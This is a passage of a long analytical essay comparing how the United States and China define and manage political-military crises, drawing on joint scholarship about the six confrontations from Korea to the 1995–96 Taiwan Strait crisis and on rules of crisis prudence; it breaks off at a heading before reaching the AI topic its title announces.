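# American and Chinese ideas of crisis and crisis management, and what they imply for a crisis over AI

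## The joint research and the confrontations it studied

Crisis management is the effort to protect a country's interests in a dangerous confrontation while avoiding an unwanted war. The United States and the People's Republic of China have managed crises with each other since 1950, with mixed results. Officials and scholars in both countries have long said that the two governments manage crises differently. In the usual account, Beijing treats a crisis as a time to stand firm on principle and, if the chance arises, to gain something, while Washington treats it as a problem and tries to lower the tension through procedures such as open lines of communication and negotiated compromise. If this account is right, the difference would matter in any new confrontation, including one over what artificial intelligence (AI) systems have done or may soon be able to do.

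Gudgel (2004) gave a harder version of this account in *Chinese Crisis Management*, a report on a conference held in Pennsylvania that October. The U.S. Army War College and two Washington think tanks sponsored the conference, which brought together more than 50 specialists on China and its armed forces. Gudgel reported from it that China's strategy aims at the greatest political advantage for China, "as opposed to resolving the crisis". The China analyst Michael Swaine gives a softer version in *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a Quincy Institute manual for American officials, current to August 2026. He writes that Chinese leaders tend to ask first who is to blame, often on moral grounds, while Americans concentrate on the immediate problem.

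Experts in each country have described the other government as the one trying to win in a crisis. Swaine's *Understanding the Historical Record*, the introduction to a joint American and Chinese volume of 2006, reports the view of one Chinese contributor, Xia Liping. In Xia's view, American leaders facing a small or medium-sized country use crisis management to extract the largest concession they can while making the smallest. Against a nuclear power they still try to win, but while keeping the danger within tolerable limits.

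### What counts as a crisis

Most American analyses, according to Swaine, define a political-military crisis by three factors:

- Core interests of the parties are at stake.
- Time is short, or the parties feel that it is.
- Great gains or losses are possible for all sides, including the threat of military conflict. Between major powers, the structure of the international system may itself be at risk.

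A crisis needs a triggering event, which may be an accident, a deliberate move or the act of a third party. The event becomes a crisis when neither side will back down.

In a near crisis, interests conflict and time is short, but there is no realistic prospect of significant military conflict. Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, credits the term to the political scientist Patrick James. A near crisis can still do lasting harm to relations and make a full crisis more likely later.

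Crisis management tries only to remove the immediate danger and leaves the underlying dispute unresolved. Swaine considers it successful when the parties avoid the worst case, above all war, and still protect or advance their core interests. The concept assumes that neither side is deliberately seeking war.

Every decision maker in a crisis faces the same dilemma. A show of resolve may provoke the escalation it was meant to prevent, but conciliation can look like weakness and invite more pressure. In March 1996, when China was firing missiles into the waters off Taiwan's ports, Washington and Beijing each wanted to alarm the other, but only up to a point. In Wu's account, the American defense secretary, William Perry, first proposed sending aircraft carriers through the Taiwan Strait. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the admiral at Pacific Command objected that this would be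 "unnecessarily provocative", and the carriers stayed out of the strait. Beijing announced the date and place of each exercise in advance and privately assured Washington that the exercises would go no further than Pingtan, an island on China's side.

Scholars have worked out rules of prudence for striking this balance, and Swaine lists eight. He warns that most of them may be quite unsuitable for a government that wants to win the crisis, meaning that only the other side backs down. If Chinese leaders do see a crisis that way, as the usual account of Beijing holds, American procedures for calming it would be directed at a government with a different aim.

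### The joint project and its neighbours

The fullest attempt to find out was a joint project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies in Beijing. Scholars and former officials from both sides met in Beijing in February 2004, and *Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006) later collected the project's studies. Swaine's introduction relies heavily on what participants said at the meeting. His Chinese co-editor, Zhang Tuosheng, directed research at the China Foundation. Goldstein (2008), reviewing the book in *The China Quarterly*, says the project aimed to draw lessons from some of the most sensitive and disputed incidents between the two countries, in the hope of making the next one less dangerous.

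The book's main method was to have an American and a Chinese specialist write separately about the same events. Allen Whiting and Zhang Baijia wrote about the Korean and Vietnam wars, and Robert Suettinger and Niu Jun about the confrontations over Taiwan. Kurt Campbell and Richard Weitz wrote the American chapter on the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Wu Baiyi wrote the Chinese one. Dennis Blair and David Bonfili wrote the American chapter on the 2001 collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter, and Zhang Tuosheng wrote the Chinese one. The points on which the two accounts agree carry special weight because the writers could easily have differed. Goldstein notes, for example, that both sides seem to accept that the memory of Korea kept them from similar miscalculations in Vietnam.

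Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar, conducted a smaller study. He spent almost a year in 2006–2007 as a fellow at the United States Institute of Peace in Washington and published his report in April 2008. He deliberately left out the Cold War cases. In those years, he argues, each side saw the other as a main enemy and war was a real possibility, whereas the crises of 1996, 1999 and 2001 arose between governments that were cooperating as well as competing.

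Wu's findings only partly support the usual account. He agrees that China's first move is to establish who is responsible, and that Americans highly value direct communication. But he finds that both governments apply pressure to win concessions, and he describes American behaviour as strongly "utilitarian", meaning that Washington tried to get as much as it could. He also faults Beijing for concluding too quickly that the embassy bombing was deliberate and for responding slowly in 2001. Wu did his own interviews with Chinese and American officials and analysts, but he relies heavily on the Carnegie volume for the events of 1999 and 2001, so agreement between the two on those events should not count as independent confirmation.

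Other joint meetings of the decade had different subjects. A separate conference in Beijing, also in February 2004, covered regional instability and emerging threats. *Preventing State Failure* (Frost 2004), written for that conference, discusses how the two countries might cooperate. According to its programme, the Carnegie Endowment's *Preventing and Resolving Conflict Across Taiwan Strait* (2005) had American and Chinese specialists discuss how a war over Taiwan might start and how to avoid it. The Army War College conference examined past Chinese behaviour case by case, but its sponsors were all American.

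### Six confrontations

Swaine classifies four of the confrontations as full-blown crises and two as near crises. The first full-blown crisis, which was combined with large-scale fighting, came in late 1950, when China sent a very large army into the Korean War after American-led forces had pushed north across the 38th parallel despite Chinese warnings. The second came in 1954–55, when China attacked small offshore islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan and American leaders responded with nuclear threats. In the third, a 1958 confrontation over the islands, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened heavy force, perhaps including nuclear weapons. The fourth came in 1995–96, when China held military exercises and fired missiles near Taiwan after Washington had let the island's president visit the United States, and Washington sent two carrier groups to the area. Many American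 officials apparently thought this was less than a full-blown crisis. The near crises were the 1999 embassy bombing, which killed three Chinese journalists during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, and the 2001 collision, in which the Chinese pilot died and the American crew had to land on a Chinese island.

The evidence is thinnest on full crises since the end of the Cold War, where it would be most useful. Only one case from that period, that of 1995–96, counts as a full crisis, and even that classification is open to dispute. The incidents of 1999 and 2001 show how officials on both sides behave when they are angry and in a hurry, but they provide much less evidence of how either government would act if it thought war was close.

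Swaine has since broadened his definition. In *Avoiding the Abyss*, a 2024 Quincy Institute paper, he counts nine major political-military crises since 1949. The list now includes the embassy bombing and the collision, as well as an episode in October 2020 when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election. A severe disruption of relations can now satisfy the third factor without any heightened chance of war. The older, stricter definition is better for testing the usual account, since a government may well stand on principle more readily when it does not expect to have to fight. Swaine concedes in the 2024 paper that, apart from the lead-up to the fighting in Korea, none of the nine seems to have carried a high likelihood of major war.

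### How far to trust the evidence

Goldstein called the 2006 volume one of the more ambitious joint projects in social science since the two countries' scholars resumed contact in the 1980s. He pointed to what was new on the Chinese side: a reassessment of Chinese motives in the Taiwan crises of the 1950s, extensive detail on decisions during the Korean and Vietnam wars, and an account of the embassy bombing that drew on interviews with people who took part in the decisions. He praised Swaine's two essays in particular.

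He complained that the book reproduced some of the distrust it described. Authors seemed "compelled to defend their side's posture", often by contrasting the other side's bad attitude with their own side's flexibility. This is unsurprising, since some of them had their own conduct or their institution's to defend. Admiral Blair led Pacific Command at the time of the 2001 collision, and according to a Chinese book that Wu cites, he proposed sending carriers to the area and the White House turned him down. Campbell had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense. The China Foundation has links to the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army. People in such positions are still worth asking because they know things that outsiders don't.

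Most of the book's general statements about Chinese and American crisis behaviour are in Swaine's introduction and conclusion, which are one American scholar's synthesis of a joint project. It would be a mistake to cite these two essays as findings that both sides endorsed. The American edition carries a notice that Zhang and the China Foundation do not necessarily endorse everything in them. Goldstein reports that the Chinese edition of 2007 replaces them with an article that uses parts of each. Swaine accepted the article's main contents but not its whole viewpoint.

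Documents could settle some of these disagreements, but few are available on the Chinese side. Swaine says that the Chinese government regards its recent crises as too sensitive for open study and does not let scholars research or publish on how its leaders use intelligence. Almost none of the Chinese chapters mention a specific piece of information that reached the leadership during a crisis. Some American observers believed that Chinese military reporting had distorted what the top leaders knew about the 2001 collision. The Chinese participants at the 2004 conference rejected this completely, along with Swaine's more general point that military intelligence is insular, and no available record could show who was right. The lack of records also affects a claim that matters more for the usual account, that China's leaders have become less absolute about principle since Mao Zedong's time. Chinese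 participants insisted on this, and Swaine thinks China's conduct in the 1990s supports them. Outsiders can observe that conduct, but they have to rely on testimony for the reasoning behind it.

China's leadership has changed as well. The volume covers decisions under Mao, Deng Xiaoping and Jiang Zemin, and Swaine thought in 2006 that the growth of specialised bureaucracies was making it harder for the top leader to dominate parts of the process. His 2026 manual instead describes a system that Xi Jinping dominates after many purges of civilian and military officials, in which fewer people take part in crisis decisions and those who do have little incentive to challenge him. The manual draws on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants. The China Foundation led these on the Chinese side, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency and Pacific Command funded them.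 This evidence is newer than the case studies, but the Chinese players were scholars, former officials and retired officers, so their reasoning is useful but indirect evidence of what Xi would decide in a crisis.

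## What each side means by a crisis, and whether China sees opportunity in it

People who claim that Beijing looks for advantage in a crisis often cite the Chinese word for crisis, *weiji*. In the popular explanation, its first character, *wei*, means danger and its second, *ji*, means opportunity. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, lists John F. Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Condoleezza Rice among the Americans who have used this line, and he notes that some people in China repeat it too. One could easily go on to claim that their vocabulary inclines the Chinese to treat a crisis as a chance to gain something.

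The explanation mistranslates *ji*, probably because *ji* also occurs in *jihui*, the ordinary word for opportunity. In *weiji*, Swaine translates it as "a critical or incipient moment", and Johnston says it means a decisive point between life and death. A *weiji* is therefore a time to be especially careful. Some Chinese specialists take *ji* here as "turning point", which implies that things could get better, but not that they will.

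Correcting the translation removes a bad argument, but a word's history cannot show how the people who use it act. The English word "crisis" comes from the Greek for a decision, which does not help anyone predict what the White House will do. Some Chinese strategists say outright that they see opportunity in a crisis, even though *ji* does not mean opportunity. Johnston cites a 2004 study from the National Defense University in Beijing which holds that a crisis includes *jihui* (opportunity). The study defends the point by dialectics, the Marxist practice of looking for opposites within the same thing. Johnston thinks this is a minority view among Chinese analysts of security crises.

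### How close the definitions are

Specialists in the two countries define a crisis in almost the same way. In *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises* (Zhang 2011), Zhang Tuosheng, Swaine's Chinese co-editor on the 2006 volume, uses three factors that nearly match the American ones: threatened interests, urgency and a serious danger of military conflict. His "quasi-crisis" is the same as the Americans' "near crisis". He adds that even a quasi-crisis can turn violent by accident, or because one side misjudges what kind of crisis it is in.

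The American definition of a crisis that Swaine reports covers possible gains as well as threats, while Zhang's mentions only threats. This runs against the usual account, in which China is the side that sees opportunity in a crisis. But definitions alone are weak evidence that either side enters a crisis hoping to gain, and so is the word *weiji*.

The Chinese military defines a crisis similarly. *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020) comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) National Defense University's textbook for senior officers. Its definition differs from Zhang's mainly in pairing the shortage of time with great uncertainty about how events will develop. The chapter also quotes a definition by two American scholars, Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld.

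Johnston traces the resemblance to Senior Colonel Hu Ping of the PLA's General Staff, who brought American ideas about crisis management to Chinese readers in the early 1990s. Some in the PLA complained that his work was too Western, but later writers kept citing it, and the 2015 edition of the university's textbook adopted the Brecher and Wilkenfeld definition. The joint Carnegie project, in which Johnston took part, also spread similar ideas within China's security bureaucracies. So the agreement shows that Chinese specialists read the American literature and found it useful. It is much weaker evidence of what China's leaders think, since they may never have read these books.

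Swaine noticed that some Chinese analysts see crises as a normal intensification of a constant rivalry. They also think that crises often have domestic origins and can last a long time. Many Western scholars instead see a crisis as a short, unusual break in otherwise stable relations.

The PLA textbook gives some support to the idea that crises are normal, stating that they have gradually become "the normal state of national security". It also classes armed clashes as high-intensity crises, or "quasi-wars", even when they involve real combat. David Santoro, president of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, emphasizes this in his chapter for the volume edited by Kamphausen (2023), *China's Military Decision-Making in Times of Crisis and Conflict*. Asia Times republished the chapter in three parts. In his reading, Chinese strategists see a military crisis as the first stage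 on a continuum that ends in total war. If he is right, a Chinese officer might regard a limited exchange of fire as part of the bargaining, while an American might think that the bargaining had failed.

Other Chinese writers distinguish a crisis more sharply from other conditions. Johnston cites one source that treats peace, crisis and war as three separate conditions. He also cites an influential 2003 study by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which belongs to the Ministry of State Security. The study describes a crisis as a break in the normal trend, after which things rarely return to how they were.

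The idea that crises often begin at home is easier to document. Johnston finds that Chinese specialists' lists of their country's crises include the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the SARS epidemic of 2003 as well as the Korean War and the embassy bombing. The CICIR study recommends that leaders manage the media to keep a dispute with another country from growing into a social crisis in China. This advice makes sense for a government worried about its hold on power, but it can also raise the stakes, because leaders who think a foreign crisis could threaten their position at home will find it harder to concede anything.

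Zhang allows for crises that last for years and alternate between intense and quiet periods. In the quiet periods, the sense of urgency fades, but the conflict of interests and the risk of fighting remain. By the strict three-factor test, such a dispute would not be a crisis during those periods.

Swaine doubted in 2006 that many people in China held these views or that they had much effect on how the two governments handled crises. In the confrontations he studied, both sides felt urgency and treated each episode as a distinct event. Officers study the textbook on their way to senior command, which is a reason to take the idea of crisis as normal somewhat more seriously now, at least for the military.

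### Starting a crisis for gain

"Opportunity" can mean several things here. A government may start a crisis to gain something, exploit a crisis that somebody else began, or use the period after a crisis to settle disputes and set up ways of preventing the next one. Evidence that a government does one of these is not evidence that it does the others.

Mao Zedong's shelling of the Nationalist-held islands in 1958 is the clearest case of China starting a crisis for gain. Zhang gives three aims for the operation, which lasted from August to October:

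- to hit back at Nationalist forces that had been harassing the mainland;
- to seize the islands off the coast of Fujian province, if the chance arose;
- to find out how far the American defence treaty with Taiwan extended.

The first aim is defensive, at least in Zhang's description, and the second is to gain territory. The third is unusual because it means that Mao used artillery to find out what the United States would fight for. When Washington responded with nuclear threats, Chinese leaders kept attacking the Nationalists while trying to avoid a direct clash with American forces, and stopped after achieving only some of their aims.

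Zhang thinks Mao learned from this crisis and the earlier one of 1954–55 that the United States would defend Taiwan itself, but did not want the Nationalists to use the offshore islands for raids on the mainland and was even less willing to be drawn into a fight over them. Mao then gave up his plan to capture Kinmen and Matsu, the two main island groups. He had come to think that leaving them in Nationalist hands would make it harder for Washington to create "two Chinas".

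The account comes from a Chinese analyst sympathetic to his government, who had no reason to exaggerate how aggressive Mao's aims were, so it is good evidence that Mao started the crisis partly for gain. It doesn't show that the method worked well. One of China's aims in the 1954–55 crisis was to stop Washington from signing a defence treaty with Taiwan, but the two signed it while the crisis was under way. In 1958 China took neither Kinmen nor Matsu.

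PLA teaching still includes this kind of crisis. The university's textbook separates accidental crises from deliberate ones and describes two kinds of deliberate crisis. In the first, a government has already decided on war and needs an excuse. In the second, it pushes a confrontation to the edge of war to force concessions, but does not want war. The 1958 crisis fits the second description quite well. The textbook presents this as a general type without recommending it, and warns that deliberate crises carry a considerable risk of getting out of control.

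According to Johnston, Chinese leaders have also sometimes used force early because they expected their position to get worse. Chinese strategists express this idea in the saying that fighting later is not as good as fighting earlier. A government acting on this logic is trying to avoid a loss, but to the other side it may look just like one trying to make a gain. Johnston cautions that there have been too few cases since Mao to tell how far this thinking has survived.

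The evidence from after the Cold War is harder to interpret. In January 1995 China built structures on Mischief Reef in the South China Sea, which the Philippines also claims. Manila said that Chinese warships had entered its waters and that the buildings were military. Zhang says that a research vessel had come to survey the reef and put up shelters for fishermen, and that Manila made things worse by sending troops to the area. If the Philippine account is right, China took the reef by fait accompli and so started a crisis for gain. If the Chinese account is right, no one in Beijing thought they were starting a crisis.

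Swaine (2023), in *Crisis Management and the Taiwan Situation*, finds no sign that Xi Jinping wants to create a crisis over Taiwan by issuing ultimatums, much less by attacking. Xi wants progress towards unification while he is in office but has set no firm deadline for it.

### Exploiting a crisis that others began

Chinese military texts give the usual account more support on this point, but some passages can mislead readers of English. In the CSIS translation of the PLA textbook, the key to preventing crises is to ensure that "opportunities are seized, and strategic initiative taken". The Chinese phrase, *zhangwo xianji*, is closer to "get ahead of events", and the passage concerns preparations to prevent a crisis, not a plan to profit from one.

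The same chapter's section on risk and opportunity describes the opportunity in a crisis as a chance to reach agreement. Because war is close, each side can show the other what it will not accept, find out how strong the other's position is, and then compromise. The examples are the Cuban missile crisis, the Suez crisis and the crises over Taiwan, each of which is said to have produced a new strategic balance. Most American scholars of crisis bargaining would not find this view unusual.

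The textbook goes further in its section on handling crises, where Santoro describes four methods. An officer may "lead the crisis", which means turning the opportunities it creates to China's advantage, or may more modestly influence its course while preventing escalation. The other two are to stop the crisis and to set it aside when a solution is out of reach or might endanger core interests. The textbook also describes handling crises as the art of compromise, but says compromise is best obtained through "fierce gaming", or hard bargaining.

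One phrase that Santoro quotes in English recommends attention to "fighting machines in crisis", which makes no sense. The character *ji* can mean "machine" as well as "chance", so the original phrase is almost certainly about fighting for the chance within the crisis. If so, the textbook makes the same play on *ji* as the popular explanation of *weiji*. That explanation is still wrong about the etymology, but the textbook teaches senior Chinese officers to look for a chance in a crisis.

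Civilian scholars write similarly. Santoro quotes Zhai Kun, who wants China to look for opportunities in crises and chaos, and Xu Zhou, who sees in a crisis "the seeds of success" as well as the roots of failure. Johnston cites a National Defense University expert who believes leaders have a duty to find and exploit any advantages a crisis offers. Johnston connects this view with *quanbian*, an old strategic idea that amounts to complete flexibility as circumstances change.

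Johnston also sees that the search for advantage could help settle a crisis or escalate it. A government that knows what it can gain on related issues may settle early, because it has something to show for the settlement. But it may also hold out for more until the other side, with nothing to gain from an agreement, escalates. He finds that Chinese specialists recognise the benefit of early settlement but offer little guidance on how to avoid holding out too long.

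The textbook shows that PLA officers learn to look for gains while they manage a crisis, but not that they, or the civilians above them, would put those gains ahead of avoiding war. Two of its four methods require restraint, and the chapter opens with a warning that losing control of a crisis could destroy what China has achieved since it began its economic reforms. Santoro therefore goes too far in concluding from such texts that China's main objective in a crisis is to "win", and that reducing the risk of escalation is at best secondary.

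China's conduct is mixed too. One of the clearest examples of exploiting someone else's move came in January 1974, near the end of the Vietnam War. South Vietnam's navy entered waters around the Paracel Islands, some of which South Vietnam held, and China attacked and took those islands. Zhang calls this a counterattack in self-defence, but he also writes that the circumstances were favourable and that China recovered the islands "in one stroke".

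The collision of September 2010 fits it less well. Japan detained a Chinese fishing boat and its crew near the Japanese-controlled Senkaku Islands, which China claims as the Diaoyu, and announced that it would deal with them under Japanese law. For Beijing, accepting this would have meant accepting Japanese jurisdiction. It protested, and when Japan kept the captain in custody, it suspended all exchanges at vice-ministerial level and above. Japan released the captain on 24 September and the tension eased. This is Zhang's account, which gives only Beijing's side, but it is not disputed that China got its captain back and gained no new control over the islands.

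The standoff at Scarborough Shoal, which began a year after Zhang's article, ended differently. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at the shoal, which both countries claim. Chinese government ships intervened, and about two months later the Philippine ships had left while the Chinese ships remained. Although a Philippine action set off the standoff, China has largely controlled access to the shoal ever since, which it had not done before.

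Swaine describes Xi's displays of force over Taiwan as mainly responses to what Beijing saw as provocations by Taipei or Washington. China held exercises after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. It reacted a little more mildly in 2023, when the next speaker met Taiwan's president in the United States, which was arguably less provocative. A government looking only for a pretext would have had little reason to vary its response like this. But Chinese military aircraft have crossed the middle line of the Taiwan Strait far more often since Pelosi's visit than before it, even after the exercises ended.

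These cases suggest that China sometimes turns a crisis that others began into a lasting gain, mostly in territorial disputes and mostly when the risk of fighting the United States is low.

### Using the aftermath

Zhang ends his article by urging China to combine crisis management with "conflict resolution" and "opportunity management". He uses the last phrase to mean that governments should cooperate wherever their interests overlap, even while they disagree on other issues, not that they should take advantage of a crisis. He advises against stopping cooperation on major issues as a way of settling differences. Beijing had done something close to this in 2010, when it suspended high-level exchanges with Japan, and he describes that decision without criticism.

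Conflict resolution, as Zhang uses the term, is closer to using the aftermath of a crisis. It means removing the cause of the conflict, not just calming it temporarily, so that the parties' aims no longer clash or the parties can achieve them without fighting. He recommends it for some of China's maritime disputes and for the remaining differences with Taiwan.

He gives some examples of China using the aftermath of a crisis constructively. In July 1995, six months after the trouble at Mischief Reef began, China told Southeast Asian foreign ministers that it was willing to settle the dispute over the Spratly Islands peacefully and under the law of the sea. In 2004, a quarrel with Japan over gas fields in the East China Sea led to talks that October. Neither effort removed the underlying dispute. China also had a good deal to gain from calming its neighbours after it had already built on Mischief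 Reef.

The effect on China's own institutions is easier to see. Zhang says the embassy bombing and the 2001 collision taught Chinese leaders how to deal with sudden crises, and that coordination within the government improved markedly afterwards. Johnston links the growth of Chinese research on the subject to these two incidents and to the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan. The collision and the September 11 attacks helped persuade CICIR to open a crisis management centre in 2002. In its 2003 study, CICIR claims that the collision led the United States and China to improve their relations. That is possible, but the September 11 attacks came only five months later and gave Washington another strong reason to want China's help.

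### Chinese leaders' dislike of crises

Many Chinese scholars and officials would object that this discussion gives opportunity too much weight. Over many years of conversations, Chinese scholars, officials and officers have given Swaine the impression that today's leaders see crises as disruptions that interfere with their goals at home and abroad and offer them very little, so they now put more effort into preventing crises or ending them early. Zhang dates the change to the end of the Cold War, with signs of it from the early 1980s. China no longer faced a major direct military threat, and its leaders had made economic development their central task.

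The record fits this reasonably well. Zhang counts ten military conflicts and wars that China took part or intervened in during the Cold War, and none with a foreign country between 1991 and his article in 2011. Johnston uses the International Crisis Behavior database, in which China's crises peak in the 1950s and the 1980s. His data run to 2007, and the last crisis in them is the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96.

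There are two reasons for caution. First, the calm depended partly on circumstances that have changed. Zhang wrote in 2011 that the chance of another Taiwan crisis had fallen significantly, because relations across the strait were improving and China's power was growing. Those relations have since become much worse, and in 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in a fight on their disputed border. Second, a leadership may sincerely want to avoid a confrontation and still try to gain from it once it has begun. What Swaine's contacts told him is good evidence that Beijing is unlikely to start a crisis for gain, but much weaker evidence of what it would do in a crisis that somebody else had started.

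### Truman and the Korean War

American presidents have also found crises useful. The American political scientist Thomas Christensen argues this in *Useful Adversaries* (1996), a study of Sino-American hostility in the early Cold War. By the spring of 1950, President Harry Truman's advisers wanted a very expensive military build-up against the Soviet Union but had good reason to doubt that Congress and the public would pay for it. After North Korea invaded the South in June, Truman used the war to win support for his larger strategy. American defence spending more than tripled within a few years, and much of the build-up served the defence of Europe.

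Christensen explains Mao's decision to shell the offshore islands in 1958 in much the same way. Mao was about to demand enormous sacrifices from the Chinese people in the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming, and a confrontation with the United States helped him mobilise them. This explanation is compatible with the three aims Zhang gives, since a leader may start a crisis for several reasons at once.

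On Christensen's account, both men used a foreign adversary to get something they wanted from their own people. The usual contrast between Beijing and Washington leaves out this domestic gain, which is different from winning an island or a concession. In some of the studies Johnston read, Chinese specialists note that an international crisis can strengthen unity and the government's legitimacy at home.

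Using a crisis in this way can also make it harder to control. Christensen argues that Truman's need to appear consistently anti-communist at home pushed him towards a harder policy on China than he would otherwise have chosen, including the refusal to recognise the new government in Beijing. When Chinese leaders tried to warn Washington in autumn 1950 not to advance through North Korea, they had no embassy to send the message through. Zhang, writing from the Chinese side, also lists the lack of diplomatic relations among the reasons the Americans wrongly concluded that China would stay out of the war.

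## American crisis management: rules of restraint and shows of force

American scholars built a theory of crisis management from cases that included the failure of China's warnings in 1950. The best known of these scholars was Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford. In a 1974 book on deterrence, he and Richard Smoke studied China's entry into the Korean War, the Taiwan crises of the 1950s, and the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba.

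The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did the most to make crisis management look like a skill that leaders could learn. President John F. Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union to take its nuclear missiles out of Cuba. He chose a naval blockade over air strikes as his first move, giving the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to think. To settle the crisis, he publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Swaine, in *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, cites Kennedy as a president who limited both his demands and his means at almost every step.

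According to Swaine, George thought that success depends not only on skill but also on how much the leaders want to avoid war and what opportunities they have to manage the crisis.

### George's theory of crisis bargaining

George treated a crisis as a kind of bargaining and compared the risks of different strategies. Limited probes and gradually increasing pressure are safer because they let a government watch how its opponent responds and stop in time. A government that carries out a fait accompli has no such chance. It is betting that the opponent is too frightened, too weak or too little committed to resist, and if it is wrong, war may follow quickly. Slow attrition begins at low risk, but the damage can build up until the opponent hits back hard.

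George was especially wary of coercive diplomacy, in which a government uses threats to make an opponent stop or undo something. He called it "particularly beguiling" for strong powers because it seems to offer success with little sacrifice. The stronger side tends to forget that a weaker opponent may care much more about the outcome and resist for that reason. Many Chinese say this about Taiwan, which they believe matters far more to Beijing than to Washington.

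### The eight rules

Johnston reduced the advice in the scholarly literature to eight rules of prudence. The version below follows Swaine's adaptation and describes how each rule is supposed to lower the risk and when it tends to fail.

1. Keep direct channels open and send clear, specific signals. This leaves each side less to guess about. Several specific demands also work better than a few vague ones, because the opponent can accept some and refuse others. The rule fails if a government cannot speak with one voice, or if the other side cannot tell who speaks for it and which of its actions are signals.
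2. Pursue limited objectives by limited means. Lower stakes give both sides less reason to take risks. Leaders find this very hard if they see a chance of a major gain or believe that they have a great deal to lose.
3. Keep military options flexible and under civilian control, escalate slowly and respond in kind. The other side then has time to study each move before it answers. This breaks down if a government thinks it must seize the initiative with a sudden blow, or if its armed forces work from fixed plans. In early 1965 American officials apparently paid too little attention to the rules of engagement for aircraft near North Vietnam, and American planes ended up in an unintended fight with Chinese fighters over Hainan.
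4. Do not turn a conflict of interests into a matter of principle. Leaders can trade interests much more easily than principles. Once they have stated a principle or a threat in public, they may be caught in a commitment trap, where any compromise looks like weakness. China ran this risk in 1999 and 2001.
5. Show self-restraint and let some provocations pass. Waiting slows the escalation and gives leaders a chance to see what the opponent is trying to do. They are unlikely to wait if hard-liners dominate the discussion or if they think their chance to act is about to disappear.
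6. Avoid ultimatums, extreme pressure and threats to the other side's core values, and leave it a way to back down without humiliation. A desperate opponent takes bigger risks and may strike first. The stronger side is the more likely to break this rule, since it expects its power to bring compliance.
7. Divide a large dispute into smaller ones. Small agreements build trust and give the two sides things to trade. They are hard to reach if one side regards the whole dispute as a question of principle or survival.
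8. Think several moves ahead about unintended consequences. Few leaders manage this under pressure, and hard-liners are prone to a particular mistake. If the opponent behaves well, they credit their own toughness, and if it behaves badly, they blame its character. They therefore overlook the possibility that their toughness caused the bad behaviour.

Some of the rules conflict. A government that answers every move in kind, for example, cannot also let some provocations pass. In the Quincy Institute's 2026 manual, Swaine now advises officials to respond in kind where they can, but not mechanically. His list has grown to thirteen rules, including new warnings against groupthink, treating a slow reply as hostile, and assuming that the other side knows one's limits. Chinese participants have accepted the guidelines in unofficial talks. The two governments have discussed many of them in an official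 working group but have not reached a final agreement.

### What the rules cost a side that wants to win

The rules are based on the assumption that neither government wants a war. Even when that is true, George saw a danger in relying on them too heavily. A government that always chooses the low-risk option may keep the peace by giving up something vital, or look so weak that the opponent asks for more.

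The rules also prohibit some of the most effective bargaining tools, which gives a government that wants to win another reason to ignore them. An ultimatum works by leaving the opponent little time. A public commitment works because everyone can see that retreating would damage the leader who made it. A side that gives up these tools while the other keeps them will probably get the worse settlement.

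Wu found this problem in the actual confrontations. After the embassy bombing, Beijing postponed high-level military contacts and suspended talks on human rights. After the 2001 collision, Washington told its officials to stop meeting their Chinese counterparts socially. Wu thinks such steps made the crises harder to manage, but he admits they helped each government get what it wanted and that neither would have had any leverage without them.

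The rules are still useful, because even a government that wants to win has good reason to avoid war with a nuclear power. But a government may know the rules well and still break them. The United States is a good test of this, because American scholars developed most of the theory and American officials have had the most practice.

### Why American leaders escalate

According to Swaine, the United States has used or threatened force in political-military crises more often than any other power since the Second World War. Its leaders seem to believe that unwanted wars often start because somebody failed to show resolve early enough. Some American analysts, such as Abram Shulsky, add that China in particular responds only to dramatic moves.

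American leaders worry about losing control of a crisis. They rely on accurate intelligence, clear communication, strict rules of engagement and superior military power to keep a dramatic move from getting out of hand. Two of these, clear communication and close control of the armed forces, are also among the eight rules, where they are meant to support restraint. In American practice, they also make leaders more willing to escalate, because a large show of force seems safer when the president can explain it to the other side and trusts his forces to obey.

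### The nuclear threats of 1954–55

During the first Taiwan crisis, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons against China to keep it from seizing the offshore islands. In March 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets, just as one would use a bullet. The two governments had no reliable direct line and communicated largely through press conferences and broadcasts. In his chapter of the joint volume, as summarised by Swaine, Robert Suettinger argues that Eisenhower was deliberately ambiguous. The American conduct clearly broke the rules on signals, gradual escalation and extreme threats.

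Eisenhower was more careful in private. He refused to let his commanders decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons, and he often rejected their advice. Intelligence reports apparently persuaded him to stop talking about nuclear weapons in public as if they were ordinary ones. How close he came to using them is uncertain, and Swaine's accounts differ. In his paper on the alliance with Japan, Swaine thinks it highly unlikely that Eisenhower was ready to use them. In the Quincy Institute's 2024 paper, he writes that others strongly dissuaded the president, which suggests that Eisenhower was at least considering it.

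The crisis eased after China's premier, Zhou Enlai, offered talks in April 1955, so one could argue that the threats worked. But Swaine judges in the 2024 paper that Mao's aims were mainly political and that he probably did not intend to widen the confrontation. If so, Eisenhower and Dulles were deterring something Mao was not planning to do. Swaine also thinks the threats almost certainly sped up China's effort to get nuclear weapons. He may well be right, but the most explicit threats cannot have started that effort, because Chinese leaders had approved a weapons programme in January 1955.

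### The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96

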